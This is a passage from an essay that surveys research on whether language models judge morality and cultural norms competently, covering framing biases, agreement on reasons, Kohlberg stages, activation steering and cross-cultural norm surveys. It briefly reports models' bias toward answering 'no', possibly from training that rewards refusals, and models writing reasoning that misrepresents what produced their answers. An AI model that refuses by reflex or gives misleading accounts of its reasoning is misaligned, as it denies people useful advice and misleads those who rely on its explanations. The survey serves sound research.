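Block's lookup machine could still pass, but the number of versions grows quickly with the number of features. A story with ten two-valued features has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and the right verdict may depend on how the features combine. Memory alone is therefore a much less plausible explanation for a model passing, though the model could still be using shallow rules that happen to work on most versions.

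### Irrelevant features that move verdicts

Models often do badly on tests of this kind. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the better overall outcome against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over taking action, than people did.

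A second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias and another that people didn't share. Except for GPT-4o, the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Suppose the son must either tell his mother or keep the diagnosis from her. He could ask "Should I tell her?" or "Should I keep it from her?" An adviser who says no to one should say yes to the other, so over many trials

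P("no" to the first) + P("no" to the second) = 1

An adviser with a bias towards "no" gets a total above 1. In the worst case, it advises the son against speaking and also against staying silent, so what he does depends on which question he happened to type.

The tendency to say "no" is the clearer fault of the two biases. A preference for inaction could reflect a defensible view, since many philosophers think harming someone is morally different from failing to prevent harm. But no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question contains "tell" or "keep". In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, warns people not to rely uncritically on models whose answers only look compelling.

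Smaller changes have also affected models' answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) used dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment and found that changing only the labels on the two options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered conclusions about which lives a model preferred to save. One small model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, had trouble following the instructions, which explains part of its failure. The larger models understood the format, so the researchers attribute their failures to how they represent or combine values. Haas, May and their co-authors similarly mention that models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

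People are also sensitive to framing. In the trolley problem, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Far fewer would push a man off a footbridge to stop it, though the numbers are the same. *A moral Turing test* (2026) collected answers to dilemmas like these from 30 people and two old models from the GPT-3.5 family, and reports that the models reproduced this difference between personal and impersonal cases. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference is a mistake. Some think that pushing the man uses him as a tool in a way that diverting the trolley doesn't. If they are right, both people and models are responding to a morally relevant difference.

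Comparing machines with people therefore keeps us from demanding a consistency that no human judge has, and it shows which failures are unlikely to come from copying human judgement. A bias towards "no" that people don't share probably comes from something else, perhaps from training that rewards refusals. But neither kind of failure, shared with people or not, shows that moral considerations play no part in a machine's answers. Assistant B did respond to the party, just as a tired magistrate who is harsher before lunch may still be responding mostly to the evidence.

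These studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact sizes of the shifts are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The method applies to those systems more readily than the numbers do.

### Agreement on verdicts and on grounds

Even measuring whether models match people's verdicts is harder than it sounds. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models rated good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

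A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be far from them, because spreading ratings further apart by a constant factor doesn't change the correlation. If people rate three actions 3, 5 and 7 out of 9, and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though two of the model's ratings are each off by two points.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their moral verdicts. The study used 500 items selected from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each item, using the same instructions. For many items, the people and models also had to choose reasons from a fixed list, which included harm, honesty, keeping promises and respect.

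Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88% or 89% of items. The human annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate, so by this standard the best models were hard to distinguish from another human one.

The reasons matched less well. Where people and models could choose several, Machidon and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of reasons two judges share divided by the number that either of them chose:

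J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If one judge picks harm and promise-keeping and the other picks harm and respect, they share one of three reasons, an overlap of 0.33.

| Choice of grounds | People with each other | Leading models with each other | People with models |
|--|--|--|--|
| Everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses, principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
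| Duties and excuses, main reason (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Fairness (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People agree with models about grounds 83% to 89% as much as they agree with each other (last and first columns), so most of the disagreement in the last column would remain if we replaced the model with a person. The leading models resemble each other much more than people do (middle column), perhaps because their developers train them on similar text with similar feedback.

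But people and the models differed in some systematic ways. In one item, the question is whether someone should pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't affect whether you owe the toll, but all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people chose "irrelevant" most often, 38% of the time, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also picked promise-keeping much less often than people did.

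A model that reacts to the theft has identified something bad but does not answer the question. The equivalent in the son's case would be an assistant that calls deception wrong in general and misses that this mother asked her doctor to leave bad news to her son. However, all five annotators had a broadly Central European background, and the fixed categories may have pushed the models toward the harshest label available. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that the reason a model selects from a list does not prove what caused its verdict.

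### Kohlberg's stages

Some researchers ask how mature a model's reasons are, rather than which reasons it gives. They usually rely on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who from the 1950s onwards presented people with dilemmas and sorted their explanations into six stages of moral development. In his best-known dilemma, people had to decide whether a man called Heinz should steal the only drug that might save his dying wife, because he can't afford to buy it. Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave, not in whether they said yes or no.

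The dilemmas in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* include Heinz's and one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. The researchers asked each question directly, then with an instruction to reason step by step, and then with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Language models sorted the more than 600 responses into stages. The reasons in this table are examples of why the son might tell his mother the truth:

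| Stage | Example of a reason | Typical share of people | Share of model responses |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | I'll get into trouble if I hide it | About 5% | 0% |
| 2. Self-interest | She may leave me less money if she finds out | About 10% | 1% |
| 3. Others' expectations | A good son is honest with his mother | About 15% | 3% |
| 4. Law and order | The law gives patients a right to know | About 50% | 10% |
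| 5. Rights and fair agreements | No fair system would let families overrule a patient | About 15% | 55% |
| 6. Universal principles | I must respect her as someone who directs her own life | About 5% | 31% |

The average is about 3.8 for people and 5.1 for the models. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17. The instruction to answer as a philosopher made no significant difference. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have acquired the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning through training, without the development that normally precedes it.

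Psychologists have long doubted the stages themselves. Kohlberg based them on interviews with boys, and Carol Gilligan argued that they undervalue an ethics of care, which emphasizes relationships and particular people. A daughter who keeps the diagnosis quiet because she knows how frightened her mother gets might score only a 3, even if she has judged the situation wisely. Other critics have found the top stages too close to the ideals of educated Western liberals. Jonathan Haidt has questioned whether the reasons matter much, since he thinks people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, a gap between a verdict and its explanation is common in people too.

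The paper acknowledges a further problem with the results for language models. Developers reward models for talking about rights, dignity and universal principles, and Kohlberg's top stages consist of such talk, so models would score highly whether or not they understood anything. This is a good reason not to treat a high stage as proof of competence, but it doesn't show that competence is missing. A professor of ethics would probably also score 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas, and she would understand what she was saying.

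The paper also claims that models give "logically indistinguishable" responses to different dilemmas, citing an intraclass correlation above 0.90. This evidence is weak, because two answers can both be scored at stage 5 and still appeal to quite different rights. Also, the version of the intraclass correlation that the paper describes measures whether the differences between models' scores stay the same across dilemmas. It would be high even if every model scored a full stage lower on one dilemma than on the rest.

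The most promising finding is the mismatch between explanations and choices. It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained specifically to reason. Overall, explanations and choices were still fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But it is unclear what a "low-stage choice" would be, because in Kohlberg's theory people can defend either choice at any stage. The son could hide the diagnosis to avoid a scene or out of a universal principle of compassion. It would be simpler to check whether a model's stated reasons support its choice at all. The paper proposes a similar test for future work, using pairs of dilemmas where the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action.

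Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, an older test based on Kohlberg's work, avoids some of these problems. It gives people two dilemmas and asks them to rate 12 arguments about each, including arguments against their own view. People score well if they rate arguments by quality and not by whether they like the conclusion. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024) gave this test to ChatGPT. It preferred arguments from Kohlberg's higher stages, but its competence scores were only medium and varied, so it was not consistently fair to arguments on both sides.

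### What researchers find inside models

Every test so far relies on what models write. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites experiments in which models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, wrote out reasoning that misrepresented what had produced their answers. To learn what caused a verdict, researchers also need to look at the network itself.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for 14 models. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that human morality has several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. When a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. Yu and colleagues wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and some about breaches of mere convention. To find a direction for care,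 they subtracted one average activation from another:

v = average(activations for care scenarios) − average(activations for comparison scenarios)

They then ran Reddit posts through the models. People had already labelled these posts by moral foundation, but the models didn't see the labels. If v captures something about care, the activations for posts about care should lie further along v than those for other text.

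All seven models that had been trained only to predict text separated all five moral foundations, so text prediction alone seems to teach a model something about moral categories. Later training changed how clearly the models separated the foundations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, care became more distinct, whereas in the smallest Qwen2.5 model all five foundations became less distinct. The separation was sometimes slight, however. The paper's minimum standard is that a relevant post scores higher than a comparison post at least 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

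This result concerns information that researchers can read out of a model, but Freire and colleagues warn that the model may not use it. Similarly, you could work out from a recruiter's notes that she noticed an applicant's regional accent, but the accent may not have affected whom she hired.

To test for an effect, Yu and colleagues changed the activations while the models were running. They added a multiple of the direction, α, to the activation h:

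h′ = h + αv

The models then answered a questionnaire about how much each moral concern matters. A positive α made them endorse the chosen foundation more strongly, and a negative α less strongly. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed almost linearly with α. The researchers also broke the activations down into narrower features, such as separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress in one Llama model. In 17 of 20 combinations, adding the ten features closest to a foundation worked at least as well as adding the whole direction.

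This is causal evidence, and much stronger than reading information out. But it concerns what causes answers to a questionnaire, and a model that agrees more strongly that compassion matters might still write the false translation. It also shows only that intervening on the directions can change answers, not that the model normally uses them to answer. Similarly, pressing gently on a closed eyelid produces patches of light, but pressure on the eye isn't how people normally see. The same interventions also shifted the models' political leanings and their answers about other values. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of shared structure, which it may be, but it also suggests that the directions are much broader than a moral reason. The son's assistant needs to respond to the fact that this woman can't check the translation, rather than have a general concern for care.

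A closer test would combine this method with the pairs. Researchers could give a model two requests that differ only in whether the mother has said she wants to know everything. They would copy the activations that represent her wish from one run into the other and see whether the advice changes to match. They would then repeat this with an irrelevant detail, such as the weekday of her appointment, which should not change the advice.

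If changing only her wish changed the advice, we would know that her wish was one of the causes, but not how it affected the advice. Her wish might lead the model to predict that the son will complain if it gets this wrong, and that prediction might be all that affects the reply. To find out, researchers would have to trace the steps in between and look for cases where what she wants differs from what would please her son.

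## Knowing the norms of a culture and taking part in them

The son says that in his family the children bear bad news for their parents. An assistant could state this norm by explaining that in many families adult children hear a diagnosis before the patient does. Applying it is harder, because the assistant would have to judge whether it covers this mother, this letter and these sisters. The sisters are party to the norm, so they can also argue over it. If one of them told their mother the truth, the others could reproach her, and she could answer that they had forgotten what the custom was for. The family might then handle the next illness differently.

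Someone who is party to a norm can correct others and be corrected by them. People who say that machines don't understand cultural values may mean that machines can't state norms, can't apply them, or can't be party to them, and the evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

### Why taking part might matter

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil continues it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he continued in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher could explain the rule again, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too.

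Wittgenstein concludes that following a rule is a practice and can't just be a matter of interpreting the rule. How people apply the rule in actual cases shows what counts as following or breaking it. He adds that thinking you are following a rule is not the same as following it. Philosophers disagree about whether this requires a community. On Saul Kripke's reading, the idea that a person has made a mistake makes sense only if there is a community that can check his answers. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker read Wittgenstein as requiring a regular practice, which one person might keep up alone.

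The family's norm resembles the series. Suppose the children have already kept a lost job and a failed exam from their mother. Those cases fit a rule that covers all bad news equally as well as a rule that covers only bad news about the children. On Kripke's reading, the family settles whether the norm extends to the mother's own cancer by what its members do next, including who objects and whether the others accept the objection. The assistant could guess the outcome, but its guess would not help settle it.

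The British philosopher Peter Winch applied Wittgenstein's idea to whole societies in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that prediction isn't enough to understand a society, and that someone who studies one must grasp the concepts its members use, much as an engineer understands his colleagues rather than his machines. He remarked that knowing how probable each Chinese word is doesn't amount to understanding Chinese, and that someone could have all those statistics without realising that he was dealing with a language. His remark is still a fair statement of the objection to language models.

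Winch also contrasts a person who has learned a rule with a dog that has learned to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its trainer gives the word. The dog responds as it was conditioned to, but the person knows what would count as a mistake. Winch thinks we understand acting honestly only as far as we understand acting dishonestly. A language model trained by feedback can usually describe in some detail what would break a norm, which the dog can't, so a critic who likened the model to the dog wouldn't be quite fair.

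The sociologist Harry Collins has tested how much an outsider can learn about a field through talk alone. He spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without building or running a detector. In an experiment reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. Collins calls the ability to talk like a member of a group interactional expertise, and distinguishes it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work as a member does.

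His result seems encouraging for machines because it shows that someone can discuss a practice very well without the skills it requires. But Collins learned to talk like a physicist by talking with physicists for years, and he doesn't think reading their papers would have been enough. Similarly, he argues that a machine could learn to balance on a bicycle, but riding in traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) argued that no computer would become fully fluent in human language without being embedded in human society. Language models have since become fluent enough to make this look doubtful, though Collins had in mind a much stricter Turing test than a five-minute casual conversation.

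### What a newcomer can learn from outside

Defenders of the machines can reply that a model's training text contains much more than statements of norms. It also includes forum quarrels in which people correct each other, letters to newspapers, and novels about awkward dinners. A model trained on this text has learned much of the practice as well as the rules.

People who are new to a culture also start as outsiders. A woman who moves to Japan at forty may first learn about gift etiquette from a guidebook, but nobody concludes that she can never understand Japanese manners. If she tears the paper off a gift in front of an older host, she may notice his slight surprise and realize that she should have waited. After a few years, she may quietly warn newer arrivals against doing the same.

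A model is also corrected, but mostly by people the developer pays to mark its answers, and they need not belong to the culture. The son can correct the assistant during their conversation, but the correction may be lost when it ends. These differences come from how companies build and sell the systems, and they could shrink. If an assistant remembered the family for years and the sisters could scold it, its position would be closer to that of the newcomer in Japan.

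Models also judge people's conduct when asked. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* described someone who either helped or refused to help another person, and asked 21 models to give the first person a good or a bad reputation. When the second person already had a good reputation, every model except Llama 2 7B judged helping as good and refusing as bad. People make this kind of judgement when they enforce norms of cooperation, though the reputations in the experiment had no consequences for anyone.

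Members also know what happens when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "metanorms" for expectations about who will enforce a norm and how, for example by public shaming or prison. The son probably knows which sister would stop speaking to him if he broke the norm. An assistant that knew only the norm wouldn't know this, even though it matters a lot to him.

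### Predicting what people find appropriate

The evidence is strongest for models' ability to state norms. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. A sample of 555 Americans each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9. Models then estimated the average rating for each scenario.

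GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average by a mean of 0.68 points, a smaller error than any of the 555 people made. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 98% of the people, and at least 96% when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers.

The comparison favours the models, however, because they tried to predict the average while the people only gave their own ratings. If half of a group rates a behaviour 3 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 5. Everyone in the group is then 2 points off, while a model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate a behaviour is, they are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. This seems plausible for belching in church, but less so for praying aloud on a bus.

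A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the difference by asking 320 people to estimate the American average too. Six models still clearly did better than the average person. People often gave extreme answers even though they were estimating an average, but their mistakes differed, so combining many people's estimates made them much more accurate. Combining the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

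Some of those mistakes suggest a lack of firsthand experience. On average, Americans rated reading in church at 6.43, and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model's estimate reflected someone reading an ordinary book. Three of the four models in their study underestimated the rating, but GPT-5 overestimated it, so the mistake doesn't appear to reflect a fixed limit on what models can learn from text.

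These studies are good evidence that a system can know a society's everyday norms without living in it. But they cover only one country, probably the one that English-language text describes best.

### Ninety societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and four models estimated each society's average rating for each scenario.

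| Model | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Correlation across societies for one scenario | Size of differences between societies (survey = 1) | Share of people the model beat |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 58% |

The first column of numbers shows that the models know fairly well which behaviours a given society accepts more than others. The second shows that they are poor at telling which societies accept a given behaviour more than others do. The third is a ratio, averaged over the 150 scenarios:

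ratio = spread of the model's estimates across societies ÷ spread of the survey averages across societies

Spread here means the standard deviation. All four models make societies look less than half as different as the survey found them to be.

A model can do well in the first column and badly in the other two because norms depend more on the situation than on the country. For example, Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that people all over the world think headphones are fine on the street and wrong at a funeral. A model could get this right everywhere by giving every country the same ratings, which would capture none of the differences between countries.

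GPT-5 beat 99% of people in the first American study, but across the 90 societies (last column) it beat only 55% on average, and as few as 5% in one of them. The two studies used different scales and scenarios, so culture doesn't explain all of the drop. The models also generally rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, which lowers their scores here even where they ranked the scenarios correctly.

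The models could distinguish societies' norms fairly well for kissing and flirting, but not for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, so the training text covers them better. If so, the models are least accurate on the norms that a culture's members find too obvious to mention, which newcomers tend to learn by getting them wrong.

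The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and in a typical society 70% of the participants were students. But the students' averages almost matched those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 about university students specifically barely improved its estimates of how societies differ.

### Applying norms on video

To apply a norm, someone has to recognise what is going on as well as know the norm. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 questions based on 1,077 short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. The model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best of five justifications. In one video, the filmer's hiking partner is stuck in mud. Helping would be cooperative, but stepping in could leave both of them stuck, so the right action is to get to dry ground first.

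People got both the action and the justification right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and choosing the same option every time would have scored 25.3%. Without the video, Gemini scored 22.1%, so it was using the video to answer. When models read a written description instead of watching the video, the best one, o3-mini, scored 41.5%.

Rezaei and colleagues studied the models' reasoning on 100 of the questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to faulty handling of norms and less than 25% to faulty perception. The two are hard to separate, though. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook the scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. Helping would have been considerate in a gym, so the model may have understood the norm and misread the scene.

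The test's design probably widened the gap too. EgoNormia excludes questions that models could answer without the video, and two people checked the answers, which favours situations that people agree about. The models also saw one frame per second, joined into a single image, so they could easily miss a glance or a hesitation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. Zhu and Lazar think that sceptics have overstated such results, including EgoNormia's, but their own evidence comes entirely from written dilemmas.

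When Rezaei and colleagues let the models look up relevant examples from the test, performance rose by 10% on other questions and nearly doubled on videos of robots. This suggests that the models' shortcomings came partly from having seen too few cases, which more data could fix.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell when a situation calls for tact, because the video stops and a question prompts the model to respond. In everyday life, people usually have to notice this without a prompt.

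### Whose norms a model follows by default

Most users don't name a country. When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name one either, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But none of the four was especially close to what Americans had actually said in the survey. When the models' answers were compared with the survey responses from 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest.

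Earlier work found a similar bias in broader values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five popular models gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared 11 models with 100 human annotators and found that the models' answers were closer to those of younger and higher-income people. Naming the country in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

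The language of the question matters as well. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model can express different values when asked the same question in English and in Chinese. So the son might get different advice if he wrote in his mother's language. That advice might also fit his family better, but the improvement is modest. Eriksson and colleagues put 30 of their scenarios to the models in the local languages of 16 societies. The models had understated how much the societies differ, and using local languages reduced this understatement by 22% to 69%, depending on the model. In a further test with four societies, the extra differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models.

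Algeria and Saudi Arabia show the limits of relying on language. People in the two countries gave different answers to the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference, whether asked in English or in Arabic.

Countries are also too coarse a unit, because people within one culture disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model reword each post so that others would be less likely to recognise it, and asked each model for as many judgements as people had given. The gap for each dilemma is

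Δ = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of model answers that say "acceptable"|

If 60% of people find an action acceptable and a model labels it acceptable every time, Δ is 0.4. The GPT models averaged about 0.25. Their answers matched people's well where people agreed, but Δ rose to 0.34 where opinion split almost evenly, because the models tended to repeat the same answer, usually "acceptable".

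This is a serious fault in a system meant to represent a population, but not obviously one in a judge, since a sensible person asked the same question thirty times would probably give the same answer each time. The narrow range of the models' reasons is more worrying. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those mentioned by the models, but only 35.2% of those mentioned by people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

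For the son, that could matter more than any verdict. An assistant that appeals to autonomy so readily will tend to treat his mother as a patient with a right to decide, which she is. It may be slower to consider that she might see it as love if her children carry this for her. Russo and colleagues widened the range of values a little by prompting models with sets of values that people tend to raise about similar topics. The diversity of values rose by 13.1%, and the models' judgements moved much closer to people's.

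### Whether the measurements are stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such studies measure anything stable. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then changed only the format, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim that a model "has" Japanese or Brazilian values means very little if reordering the options changes its answers by more than the difference between those countries.

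They also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some issues didn't predict its closeness on others, and that telling a model to answer from a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. People's values aren't perfectly consistent across issues either, but listing "strongly disagree" first on a questionnaire doesn't make a Japanese participant answer like a Brazilian one.

This criticism most weakens studies that ask a model for its own values and then place it on a map of countries. It does less to weaken the finding that models understate cultural differences. Eriksson and colleagues registered that prediction before testing three of their four models, and it held for all three. They also tried another question and another rating scale on 30 of the scenarios, and each model still made societies look too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025)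 found the same pattern with broader values, with models placing nearly all countries close to the middle of each scale. They didn't test reversed options, so the exact figures remain somewhat uncertain.

### Moral pluralism and culturally specific tests

Haas, May and their co-authors argue that morality varies a lot between cultures and between domains, such as medicine and friendship. They call this the problem of pluralism. Even in the same town, the mother's doctor and her son may owe her different kinds of candour. According to UAB Reporter, clever test design might solve the other problems they raise, such as models having memorised the answers, but it can't solve this one. The researchers suggest that the world may need a "global initiative for the development of culturally specific evaluations of moral competence."

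Testing moral competence across cultures is difficult partly because testers must decide which answers count as correct. If they use one answer key for everyone, they risk judging other cultures by the values of whoever wrote it. If they accept whatever each culture approves, a model could perform well without being competent, by working out where the user comes from and agreeing with local opinion.

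A better test might start by asking members of a culture which facts should change the advice, and then vary those facts. People who know families like the son's could say whether it matters that he is the eldest, that his mother has asked her doctor to speak to him, or that she has started giving away her jewellery. The score would depend on whether the assistant's advice changed for reasons that members recognise, so two assistants could give different advice and both pass.

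Someone would still have to choose the members. The son and his mother belong to the same culture but may disagree about this question, and a panel of sons would write a different test from a panel of mothers. It would be sensible to record such disagreements instead of averaging them away, since Russo's results suggest that models already average too much.

### A norm that its own members rejected

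For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, bending the toes under and often breaking the arch, to keep the feet very small. Mothers usually did the binding, many because they loved their daughters and knew that a girl with natural feet might not find a husband. Chinese reformers campaigned against the custom in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and it largely disappeared within a few generations.

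Suppose Strimling's test were given to mothers in a district where almost everyone approved of foot-binding. A model that predicted approval would score very well, while a mother who thought the practice was cruel would get one of the worst scores, because the test counts any distance from the average as error. This is the correct result for a test of whether someone knows what a culture approves of. But the mother would be right about foot-binding and her neighbours wrong, so knowing what a culture approves of can't be the same as judging what is right.

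People who claim that machines don't understand cultural values sometimes confuse knowing a culture's norms with taking part in them. A model can report that most people in a society accept a practice and add that the practice is wrong, as current models do with foot-binding. This proves little, because their training text also condemns it and the facsimile problem applies. A more informative experiment would use a model trained only on text from before the reform movement. Researchers could see whether it ever treated the girls' pain as an objection, or identified a conflict with the Confucian teaching that children should not harm the bodies their parents gave them. Reformers could appeal to both without borrowing values from abroad.

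Models don't seem to understand very well how everyday norms change. Eriksson and colleagues had them estimate how acceptable 120 scenarios were at the time of asking and twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with surveys from the early 2000s and 2023–24. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have given the right direction 56% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got it right 46% to 52% of the time, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 65%, did better than always guessing.

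Being party to a norm doesn't seem necessary for judging it, but it does matter for changing it. Some of the early campaigners against foot-binding were foreign missionaries, who could see what it did to the girls. One obstacle to ending the practice was that if a family stopped alone, its daughters might never marry. So parents joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A language model could have written every argument in the reformers' pamphlets, but it couldn't have made that promise, because it has no children.

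## Whether moral understanding requires feeling

Many people doubt that a machine can understand morality because they think it has no feelings, which is a simpler objection than that it doesn't belong to a culture. The assistant can write that the mother may feel betrayed if she finds out later, but it has never been betrayed or ill, and it presumably isn't worried about her.

We can set out this argument from feeling in four steps:

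1. Moral concepts, such as cruelty and kindness, are about harm to others and concern for them.
2. A being that can feel neither harm nor concern may learn the words for these concepts, but it doesn't have the concepts.
3. Machines feel neither.
4. So machines have moral words without moral concepts, and can't understand why anything is right or wrong.

Most of the dispute is about the second step, which requires both knowing from experience what being hurt is like and caring when other people are hurt. A bully may know very well what being hurt is like but hardly care when others are hurt.

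### Hume, Haugeland and moral zombies

David Hume wrote the classic defence of both demands. He held that our simple ideas are copies of earlier experiences, so a man born blind can't form an idea of colour. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) he applied this to character, writing that a man of mild manners can form no idea of deep-rooted revenge or cruelty. His *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) makes a separate argument about moral judgement. If you examine all the facts of a wilful murder, he says, you will find motives, intentions and actions, but you won't find the vice until you look inward and find a feeling of disapproval. If he is right, a being without feelings could know every fact about a murder and still miss what is wrong with it.

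The American philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, not ethics, and thought that following an ordinary story requires a sense of what is at stake for the people in it, which only a being that cares how its own life goes can have. Language models now answer questions about stories of guilt and folly quite well. Haugeland could reply that they do so without really understanding. But much of his complaint's appeal was that it explained a visible failure in how machines handled stories, and under this reply it no longer does.

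In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) applies Hume's view to algorithms. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but because it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. She writes that for an AI that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

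People, by contrast, have what she calls an internal moral lab. When we imagine injuring someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, which helps to steer us. She doesn't think we need to have felt every kind of pain. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, as long as they have some sense of what pain is. Hume similarly allowed that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. On both accounts, a little experience is enough to imagine what we haven't felt or seen, but a being with no experience could not do this.

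Some of Véliz's supporting points are out of date. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, but when Chiu and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with an expert's case for the other side, the models usually changed their choice. She also expects programmers to use proxies for morality and add exceptions one at a time, so that a system told never to make people cry would need an exception for vaccinating children. Developers don't build language models this way. Her main argument doesn't depend on these points, because it would also apply to a model that gave perfect moral advice but felt nothing.

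### What psychopaths know

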